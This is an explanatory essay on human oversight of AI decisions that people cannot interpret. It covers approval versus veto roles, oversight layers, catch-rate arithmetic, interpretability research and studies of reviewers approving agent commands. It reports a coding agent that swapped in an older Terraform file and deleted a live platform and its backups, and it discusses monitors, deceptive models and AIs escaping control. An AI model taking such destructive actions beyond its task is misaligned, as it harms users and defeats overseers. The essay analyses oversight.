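# Human oversight of AI decisions that people cannot fully interpret

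## Background: what overseeing an opaque decision involves

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what the system does and can change, stop or reverse it. The people an organisation assigns to this work are called overseers. With many current systems, overseers cannot check a decision in the most obvious way, by going through the reasons for it. They can see the input and the output, but the process between them is too long, too fast or too strange to follow. A decision is opaque if the overseer cannot follow its actual grounds in the time available, or at all. Overseeing an opaque decision means finding another basis for allowing or stopping it.

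Intensive-care doctors who treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, for example, have to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, and nobody knows the best doses for a given patient. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 of these doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient, a researcher playing the nurse, and a screen showing dose recommendations. The recommendations were presented as coming from an AI system, but the researchers had written them. Each doctor saw six patients, and for each one chose doses, looked at the recommendation and chose again. For two of the six patients, the recommendation was dangerous, with extreme over- or underdosing. The doctors also said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.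 They said they would have stopped 83% of the dangerous recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

Festor and colleagues call the doctor's position a "mysterious oracle dilemma". A system good enough to improve on ordinary care will sometimes recommend a dose that no doctor would have chosen, so an unusual recommendation may be either a mistake or an improvement. The screen showed explanations, such as which of the patient's measurements had counted most, but the doctors looked at them no more when the advice was dangerous than when it was safe.

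### In the loop and on the loop

Suppose an AI recommends drug doses for hospital patients. A doctor who must approve each dose before the patient gets it is a human in the loop. If a pump instead gives the recommended dose automatically while the doctor watches and can stop it, the doctor is a human on the loop.

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that approving a computer's decision and having the power to veto it are different kinds of role. An older scale of automation treats the difference as one of degree: at level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto it. Baum and Laux compare the approver to a gate, because the approver helps produce the decision. They compare the person with a veto to a switch, because that person stands outside a process that runs anyway and can only correct it.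 If the approver goes to lunch, decisions stop, but they continue if the person with the veto does.

Requiring a signature for every decision does not make the gate safer if the approver signs everything out of haste, trust or approval fatigue, because the approver then has no effect on which decisions go through. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone whom the organisation has prepared for the role and who can consciously monitor the system and intervene to substantially reduce its risks. Signing a form meets none of those conditions. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, draw the same conclusion from the taxonomy: a gate that people pass as routine "supplies no oversight at all". Someone on the loop who watches all day without intervening, however, may be overseeing well if they would have stopped a bad decision. Assessing an overseer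 therefore requires finding out what would have happened to a bad decision, and a log of approvals does not contain that information.

This is partly a matter of definition. Baum and Laux reserve the word "oversight" for correction from outside, so a doctor who approves each dose and also checks it carefully has two roles. Others use the word more loosely. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg listed approval of outputs among the activities that help to reduce risk and keep people accountable. Under either definition, a person who has to act before the work can proceed knows the work well but may lose the distance needed to judge it. Baum and Laux suggest that, where nobody else is available, someone independent at another level of the organisation should at least review the pattern of decisions.

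Being on the loop does not guarantee effective oversight either. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata) describes using a coding agent, an AI system that runs commands on a computer by itself, to remove duplicate cloud resources in February 2026. The agent said it would delete them with Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure according to a file listing what exists. Terraform had created the duplicates, so this "looked logical", and Grigorev let it run. But the agent had meanwhile replaced the file with an older one that listed a live course platform. The command deleted the platform, its database and the automatic backups, and the cloud provider took a day to restore the data. Grigorev could have stopped the command but did not know it would delete the platform. Agents no longer run such commands there. Grigorev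 now reads every plan and runs it by hand, and so has moved from on the loop to in the loop.

The timing of oversight matters as much as the overseer's position. Baum and Laux call on-the-loop work synchronous if the person can step in before a given decision takes effect, and asynchronous if the person reviews logs afterwards and changes how the system behaves in future. In the anticipatory form, a person sets limits in advance and revises them based on what the system does. Their example is a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. No driver can correct the braking as it happens, but someone can adjust beforehand how easily it triggers. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) mentions high-frequency trading, where no human is fast enough to intervene. People can oversee systems like these only before and after the decision.

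### The task layer and the oversight layer

An organisation's oversight of AI is more complex than one person with a stop button. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account. The paper grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, and responds in part to Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

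Their framework separates the task layer, where the work gets done, from the oversight layer, where people monitor that work. One of their running examples is reading head scans for bleeding in the brain. The task layer includes the goal of finding the bleed quickly, an AI tool that highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding, the radiologists and emergency doctors who use the tool, and the hospital's protocols. The goal of the oversight layer is to catch and correct diagnostic errors and workflow problems. This layer includes people such as a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses, software for recording those diagnoses, and working time set aside for oversight. The working time is easy to forget, but naming an overseer without allotting hours leaves the oversight layer unstaffed.

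Monitoring and intervention connect the layers. The overseer monitors the task layer for signs of trouble, assesses the risk and decides whether to intervene by correcting an output, halting the process or passing the case to someone else. After any intervention, the overseer watches its effects.

According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring requires that the relevant signs are available and that the overseer notices them and reads them correctly. To intervene, the overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is still possible at that moment. They don't list following the system's reasoning as a requirement for either activity. The signs they mention include broken rules of the field, a mismatch with a trusted outside benchmark, and outputs that drift from the usual distribution. Oversight of opaque decisions is possible because a person can notice any of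 these signs without knowing how the system reached its answer.

The oversight layer usually has to divide further, because some problems show up only across many cases. In the head-scan example the division looks like this:

| Layer | Who watches | What they look at | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist on the case | One patient's scan, with the AI tool's flag and score | Override the tool, correct the report, seek a second opinion |
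| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, changes in performance over weeks or months | Retrain the tool, limit it to certain patients, suspend it |
| Compliance | Compliance officers and regulators | Audit findings, reports of harm, use outside the approved purpose | Order retraining, restrict use, withdraw certification |

If a tool misses bleeds slightly more often after the hospital buys a new scanner, individual radiologists may see no cause for alarm. Someone could see the change at the systemic layer of oversight.

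Gaube and colleagues tried the framework on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis by filling in a template for each. In the hiring case, writing down the roles revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. But the exercises only described the cases and did not measure whether an organisation that uses the framework catches more errors.

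### Where the opacity comes from

Whether a decision is opaque depends on who is examining it and how long they have. A decision that is opaque to a doctor with five minutes may be fairly clear to an engineer with a month. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) uses a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything relevant about how it works. Humphreys also defined a stronger kind of opacity, in which the person could not find out, and he counted limits of time, money and computing power among the obstacles.

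Sometimes volume and speed are the only obstacles to oversight. The file that Grigorev's agent swapped in was easy to understand, but the swap went unnoticed among many other steps. Wood and Rebera add that developers may replace a model within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing it. Slowing the system down or reviewing a sample helps with this kind of opacity.

A decision can also be opaque because it is too complex to understand, even when nothing about it is secret. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) discusses computations with more relevant steps than a human can follow, and most current AI systems are of this kind. They are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output by multiplying and adding an enormous quantity of numbers. In a network that reads head scans, some of these numbers, the weights, come from training and stay the same for every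 scan. Others, the activations, are intermediate results that the network computes for each scan. Engineers who run the network can record every activation, and a person could check any single calculation, but nobody can take in the whole computation.

Extra time and staff help less when a model relies on unfamiliar concepts. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, gives an example from psychiatry. Researchers who build a model by hand choose measurements that psychiatrists already understand, such as the thickness of the brain's outer layer. A neural network can instead build its own features from the pixels, and these may not match anything psychiatrists have a name for. This makes it hard to tell a real discovery from a shortcut, as when a network sorts scans into cancer and non-cancer using a non-medical mark in the image. Humphreys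 feared that such systems would push people out of science altogether. Ratti thinks this is too pessimistic, because scientists keep control over other important parts of the process.

These sources of opacity usually occur together. Wood and Rebera hold that virtually every system that learns from large datasets is opaque both in practice, because of its size, and in principle, because no human fully knows what it has learned. Many language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called the chain of thought, is far easier to read than activations, but it may leave out what matters, as the sensible-sounding reason for running Terraform did.

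### How to count what a check catches

Any person or program that checks decisions will miss some bad ones and stop some acceptable ones, and the doctors in the simulated ward did both. Their catch rate (also called recall), the share of bad decisions they stopped, was 83%. Their false positive rate, the share of acceptable decisions they stopped, was 29%. The base rate, the share of all decisions that are bad, does not depend on the checker. The researchers set it at one in three for the experiment. At that base rate, roughly 63 of the doctors' 107 stops were justified.

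Now suppose that a hospital uses a better system that makes dangerous recommendations only 1% of the time, and that doctors still stop dangerous and safe recommendations at the same rates. Out of 10,000 recommendations, 100 are dangerous. The doctors stop 83 of these and let 17 through, and they also stop 2,871 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only about one in 36 of their 2,954 stops is justified, even though they are as good at telling dangerous recommendations from safe ones as they were before.

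The same arithmetic applies to a monitor, an automated check that gives each decision a score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bad decisions but also flags more good ones.

Calculating either rate also requires knowing which decisions were bad. Festor and colleagues had independent specialists to vouch for their scenarios. They also used extreme doses, which they acknowledge may make doctors look better at stopping dangerous advice than they are. A hospital using a real system that sometimes makes better decisions than its doctors would struggle to tell which decisions were bad.

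### Three ways to check an opaque decision

An overseer who cannot simply follow a decision can still try to interpret it, using tools and tests to find out why the system made it. In Grigorev's case the answer would have been the swapped file, and anyone who knew of it would have stopped the command. Interpretation gives the most useful kind of answer when it works, but all the sources of opacity described above make it difficult.

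Anomaly detection checks whether a system is behaving as it did when people had good reason to trust it. It can compare outputs or activations, and it does not require an explanation of the behavior. It would probably have flagged a command to delete an entire platform during a clean-up of a few duplicates. But unusual behavior is not always wrong, and a dose that improves on ordinary care may look as unusual as a dangerous one.

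The overseer can also check whether an action is acceptable before it takes effect, regardless of the system's reasons for it. The check can use rules, a simulation, a second model or a proof. Grigorev, for example, has since turned on deletion protection, which prevents the database from being deleted until someone explicitly turns the protection off. This protection works even if nobody understands the agent, but it covers only the harms that somebody thought of in advance.

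## How far an opaque decision can be explained to a reviewer

A reviewer, meaning an overseer who has to judge a particular decision, can use an explanation only if it is in terms the reviewer already knows or can learn in time. If a program refuses loans to anyone below a certain income, any bank clerk can understand why. But the terms needed to explain a neural network's decision may not exist yet if the network has built its own features from the data.

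### Concepts that only the machine uses

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, draw the problem as two overlapping circles. Circle M contains the machine's concepts and knowledge, and circle H contains those of humans. Most attempts to explain AI systems cover only the overlap. The part of M outside H, written M−H, contains the concepts and knowledge that the machine uses and people lack.

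*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) takes an example from Go to illustrate M−H, the set of concepts that machines have and humans lack. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators. The move was exceptionally strong, but according to the paper, people have yet to understand the general concept behind it.

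The overlap between human and machine concepts can be large even when a machine has learned nothing from people. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess entirely by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human chess concepts could be read from its activations. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found that the overlap varies within a single network, in this case a different chess program with 18 successive layers. Their best method detected concepts such as control of the centre with 80–85% accuracy in the early layers, but accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65% by layer 15. Guessing would give about 50%. They call the deeper layers alien, but the network may instead have dropped information it no longer needs when it is about to settle on a move.

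### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tried to find concepts in M−H and move them into H. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search that plays out possible continuations, so for any position there is a line of play it prefers and there are others it rates lower. The researchers recorded the activations at each step of both kinds of line and looked for a list of numbers, v, that told them apart:

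minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activations at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is those of an inferior one. Multiplying each activation by the matching number in v and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. The constraint requires the preferred line to score at least as high as the inferior one at every step. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the total size of the numbers in v, pushes most of them to zero, leaving only those needed to satisfy the constraint. To find advanced concepts, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

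The search for concepts in AlphaZero produced many candidates, some of which were familiar ideas or patterns that fitted only one position. The researchers therefore tested whether another network could learn each concept. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some examples of the concept, tested it on others, and compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then checked the rest for novelty, keeping a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced it better than patterns from human games did. This check removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

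The human pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

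| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero instead plays it to g5, lets a black pawn attack it, and then retreats to e3. Though the detour looks pointless, the pawn's advance weakens the cover around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, whereas the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn's advance. Provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess, but what AlphaZero combined it with was surprising. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4, but Schut and colleagues concede that it is hard to say exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common.

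The four players together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. With so few players and puzzles, some of the gain could be due to chance if the final puzzles happened to be easier. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may also have primed the players to look for odd moves in general, and the study had no comparison group practising on unrelated AlphaZero puzzles to test for this. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, which seems right. It suggests that people can learn some machine-only concepts from examples, but the players were among the best in the world, each worked through 36 to 48 hard puzzles, and they still missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves afterwards.

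### Does an understandable explanation always exist?

The chess study can't show how much of M people could never understand, because its filters kept only concepts that another network could learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a concept alien if a model's behaviour depends on it and people could never understand it. Mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network by tracing cause and effect through its internal computation, would fail if many important concepts were alien. The field therefore depends on an assumption they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligent system, within some class of complexity that the paper leaves undefined. The weak form is that they can understand most of it.

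Ayonrinde and Jaburi present this as a conjecture and offer no arguments for it, but their wider account suggests one. It starts from the premise that a network which handles new cases well must have picked up regularities in the world, so a description shorter than the network could capture how it works. This is plausible, and researchers have found algorithms inside some networks. But as Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge, networks also memorise answers and rely on bundles of faulty rules of thumb. A reviewer looking for mistakes is likely to encounter those parts too.

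Getting from a short description to one that people can understand takes a further premise, since a zip file is shorter than the original document but much harder to read. Optimists hope that human understanding is universal in the way that computers are. Given enough time and memory, any general-purpose computer can run any other's programs, and perhaps people with enough time, notes and good tools could likewise follow any explanation. Nobody has shown this, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave it to future work.

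Even if the conjecture is true and the explanations exist, somebody still has to find them. Mechanistic explanations also cover only the network, while an agent's behaviour depends on its tools and files too. A perfect explanation of the network in Grigorev's coding agent might have left out the swapped file that led to the deletion.

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that for some decisions no explanation is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. The claim is about superintelligent systems acting in unrestricted domains. He accepts that people can fully explain simple, narrow systems, such as a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

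Yampolskiy argues from the example of a network that decides on loans using a hundred facts about the applicant. Listing all hundred with their weights would tell the applicant nothing useful, and naming only the top two would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and might have changed the outcome. An engineer can often check whether they could have changed it. If an applicant's debts are so large that no realistic values of the other facts would have led to approval, then "refused because of the debts" accurately explains the refusal, though it doesn't fully explain the score. For a borderline applicant, Yampolskiy is right that a short explanation would be inaccurate.

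The paper also reduces explanation to compression. No method can shorten every sequence without losing information, because there are more sequences of a given length than there are shorter ones. This theorem shows only that some sequences resist compression. Yampolskiy's conclusion requires the decisions of real systems to be among them, and those of a network that has learned regularities probably aren't. An explanation can also leave out whatever doesn't affect the decision. Yampolskiy rejects limiting an AI to decisions it can explain because that would rule out better decisions, though an overseer might accept that loss.

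Yampolskiy's argument from logic is weaker. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is, roughly, that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Yampolskiy maps decisions onto mathematical statements and explanations onto proofs, and infers that some decisions have no explanation. But the paper doesn't show that any actual decision corresponds to an unprovable statement. A record of the computation also shows how a system reached its output, whether or not anyone can prove the output was the best one. Yampolskiy grants that the mapping need not preserve meaning and treats it as a tool for showing impossibility in some cases.

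The argument from human limits is more persuasive. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, and adults tell small children that a stork brings babies because the children wouldn't understand the full account. Yampolskiy expects a similar or larger gap between a superintelligence and the smartest human. Writing and software help people follow more than they could unaided, as they do in mathematics, but using them takes time.

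The two papers are closer on this last point than they first appear. Ayonrinde and Jaburi promise understanding only with sufficient time and aids, and Yampolskiy allows that people with infinite time might in theory follow what they cannot in practice. The papers differ more over accuracy. Yampolskiy asks for 100%, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the precision an explanation needs depends on how it will be used. A reviewer usually has a deadline and a particular worry, so a partial explanation may be enough if it covers that worry.

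### New words, conversations and the clock

Hewitt and colleagues think that ordinary vocabulary is an obstacle. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single activation that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather give it a new label, such as "sentiment" with a small M attached, as a reminder that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one in unknown ways. They grant that a long description in existing words might work instead, but people can't easily think or talk with a paragraph in place of a word, just as it would be awkward to discuss houses without the word "house".

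Hewitt and colleagues created a new word for a language model's own sense of a good answer. They had Google's Gemma write several answers to each of a set of requests and score them. They then added the word to Gemma's vocabulary and adjusted only the numbers representing it, so that asking for a "good" answer in the new sense favoured the kind Gemma scored highly. Answers to requests for something extremely good in this sense averaged 3.8 on Gemma's own scale, against 3.2 for extremely not good. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, Gemma refused on safety grounds, and refusals were often among the answers it scored lowest. The gap is small and the concept is simple. Hewitt and colleagues note that people can refer to a concept without understanding it, and the experiment did not test whether people came to understand this word.

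A person could instead ask the model to teach them. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose conversations in which a language model keeps track of what the user knows and adapts its explanations to fit. For example, if a chess player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvres, the model might set puzzles to match. The proposal rests on hypothetical examples so far. Kim and colleagues also warn that models have little insight into why they behave as they do, and that the method is less suitable for high-stakes safety work if the model might be deceptive. They suggest that researchers could question a model while altering its activations, to check whether its account fits the changes. A separate approach uses tools that translate activations into words without relying on the model's cooperation.

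These methods take too long to use in the seconds before a pump delivers a dose or an agent runs a command. The grandmasters needed dozens of puzzles. Engineers need time to train a new word, and reviewers need time to learn it. A conversation takes several turns that someone has to read, and tracing a decision through a network's internals is a research task. An organisation has to do this work beforehand, and it is worthwhile only for concepts that recur often. A reviewer who has already learned a concept may recognise it at a glance, as a chess player recognises a fork. But the reviewer may have to learn again when the developer replaces the model, which Wood and Rebera note can happen within weeks.

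### Testing understanding by prediction

Whatever method an organisation uses to explain a decision, it needs to check whether the reviewer understands it. A practical test is to ask the reviewer to predict what the system will do in new cases. Researchers call this simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, in which someone sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output, from counterfactual simulation, in which they see a complete case with its explanation and predict what happens when a detail changes.

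Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether a language model's explanations help others predict its answers to counterfactual questions, which are altered versions of a question it has already answered. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" People and judges, which were themselves language models, saw the original yes/no question and the model's answer, then predicted its answer to the altered question, once without the explanation and once with it. The explanations improved the predictions of both groups. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and by about 15 for a stronger one, which could already predict more without help. Justifications that the model wrote after answering helped the judges about as much as its step-by-step reasoning did. Using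 models as judges costs less than recruiting people, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can make predictions without using the explanation.

To apply the test to a loan system, an organisation could show its reviewers some decisions with explanations and then give them perhaps 40 new applications, including some they have already seen with one fact changed. The reviewers predict what the system will decide, which may differ from what they think it should decide. A second group sees the same decisions without explanations and makes the same predictions. This comparison is needed because reviewers can score highly without learning anything from the explanations. If the system approves 90% of applications, a reviewer who always predicts approval will be right 90% of the time. Cases the system is known to get wrong are especially useful, because a competent reviewer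 can predict its correct decisions just by working out the right answer.

A persuasive explanation can fail this test because the reasons a reviewer finds sensible may not be the ones that drive the output. Suppose the system attributes a refusal to low income and a short credit history. The reviewer finds this reasonable and predicts that the same applicant with a higher income would get the loan. If the system refuses again because of the other 98 facts, the explanation was wrong, or at least badly incomplete. People also give explanations like this. Yampolskiy cites experiments on patients with split brains, who make up reasons for their actions after the fact. How convincing reviewers find an explanation is therefore a poor measure of what they have learned from it, though it may well affect how far they rely on the system.

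The opposite can happen as well. The grandmasters got better at predicting AlphaZero's moves although nobody had explained them in words.

Passing the test is also limited evidence that an explanation is right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as the model from one that also matches its internal steps, and a prediction test checks only the outputs. An explanation that matches only the outputs may break down on cases unlike those in the test. The test can also miss rare failures. If a system goes badly wrong in 1% of cases, a random set of 40 will contain no such case about two times in three. A good score is evidence about the kinds of cases tested, so an organisation should choose test cases that resemble the decisions it worries about most.

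### Understanding a decision and having enough evidence to act

A reviewer can understand a decision and still not know whether to allow it. A grandmaster may see the idea behind AlphaZero's queen sacrifice, but has to work through Black's replies to know whether it succeeds. Yampolskiy describes an ideal explanation as a proof that the decision is correct, such as a chess program's proof that a sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. A reviewer could check every line of that proof, or have a program check it, and then allow the move without understanding the idea behind it.

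A reviewer can need even less understanding to stop a decision. For example, a dose above a known safe maximum is reason enough to refuse it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish reasons based on the content of a model's explanation from outside reasons, such as the model's track record. Researchers in their field look for the first kind, but a reviewer can use both, and an explanation that has passed the prediction test is further evidence.

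How much evidence a reviewer needs depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. A slight doubt justifies stopping a command that deletes a database, because the delay is usually only a few minutes. Withholding a drug from a patient with sepsis can itself do harm, so the doctor needs good evidence for refusing the dose as well as for giving it.

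## How well people review machine decisions, and what speed does to them

A reviewer can have enough evidence to stop a bad decision and still approve it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has a coding agent called Claude Code that used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers used the agent in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and nothing dangerous ran when they approved it.

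Anthropic put the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that screens each action before the agent carries it out. The check blocked 89% of them. The published figures are detailed enough to show how the two overlap:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that got past the automated check. If the testers and the check had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16. Presumably the commands that the check missed were harder for people too. Adding a person after the check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

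The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the fall could be because testers who approve everything quickly get through more prompts than those who read them, so careless testers may be overrepresented among those who reached the fiftieth.

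Anthropic sells the product and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The published results give no false positive rates for this experiment, which matter because a reviewer who refused every command would have caught all the dangerous ones. The study is weak evidence of how well an engineer would review commands on a system they know well, and weaker evidence of how well radiologists or loan officers would review machine decisions. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that the automated check is better than constant approvals, but points out in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) that it still lets 11% of the dangerous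 commands through. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand.

### Approvals in ordinary use

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% reported in its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) in March. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 99 prompts in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting a piece of work, so they evidently read plans, which arrive less often than permission prompts and describe a whole course of action. But they may reject a plan only because they want the work done differently, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one.

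Many users have stopped reviewing individual commands. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point turned off the approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions now start with the prompts turned off. Others have written rules that allow more than they appear to, such as one that allows any program written in the Python language, which can delete files as easily as a shell command can.

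Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* discusses an Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Resilient Cyber interprets this as a deliberate move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving, and does not necessarily mean that trust has grown.

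*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt when needed read its approval requests less closely. An organisation that counts watching and approval as separate safeguards may therefore be counting the same attention twice. Watching also works only if the person understands what is about to happen, and Grigorev did not.

Review often fails partly because of the prompts themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 the prompt left out information the user needed. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script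 contains. The reports don't cover sessions where nothing went wrong, so these numbers can't show how risky it is to let agents act without asking or to approve uninformative prompts.

Anthropic tried to measure the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data, and had a model grade each one on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users weren't randomly assigned to a mode. If people keep manual approval for their riskiest work, this gap would appear even if both checks were equally good.

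### Why reviewers miss what is in front of them

The doctors in the simulated intensive-care ward had a catch rate of 83%, six times the testers'. Their expertise and the extreme doses probably helped, but dangerous advice was also common there, while the testers had one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones. After 50 harmless prompts, a person reasonably expects the next to be harmless too, and so looks less carefully. A catch rate therefore depends on the job as well as the person, and it will usually fall if the organisation moves that person to a job where bad decisions are rarer.

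In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, cited earlier vigilance research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Plant designers had automated the work because they thought people were unreliable, but then asked those same people to watch the machine, a job people do badly.

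Bainbridge also argues that automation erodes operators' skill. An operator who controls a process by hand gets constant practice and knows how the process responds. Automation takes away that practice, yet the operator still has to take over when the machine fails, likely in an unusual situation that calls for more skill than ordinary running did. The first generation of overseers can rely on what they learned before the machine arrived, but their successors may never have done the work. In the head-scan example, a hospital could still employ someone to override the tool after its staff had lost much of their ability to read a scan without it.

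The same paper anticipates the difficulty of reviewing opaque decisions. If a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more factors than a person, or weigh them faster, the person cannot check in real time that it is deciding correctly, only whether the result seems acceptable. And if the organisation brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is hard to see why human judgement should settle a disagreement between the two. The doctors in Festor and colleagues' study faced this dilemma.

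People also tend to accept a machine's output instead of checking for themselves, which researchers call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this leads to two kinds of mistake. Errors of commission happen when someone follows wrong advice, for example by giving a dangerous dose because the machine recommends it. Errors of omission happen when someone overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a radiologist passes quickly over a scan that the tool has marked clear.

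The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions presented as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. Many approval systems also make refusing more work than approving, because approving takes one click while refusing means finding out what is wrong and sometimes explaining it to a colleague.

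Expertise doesn't reliably protect against automation bias. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a study in which 50 professional mammogram readers worked with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers detected significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used it. The group is small, but the result fits errors of omission, because a skilled reader who would otherwise search the whole image may search less of it after the software marks some areas.

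With agents, the same problem develops gradually. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in security, intelligence and AI safety for *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how to detect AI systems that have slipped out of human control. They conclude that as agents prove useful, operators review the output less critically, lose track of what the agent has done, and hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. This conclusion rests on expert opinion, but it matches Bainbridge's argument and the approval figures.

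### What a person adds to the decision

Besides approving commands, people often review a machine's recommendation and make the final decision themselves, in the hope that the two together will do better than either alone.

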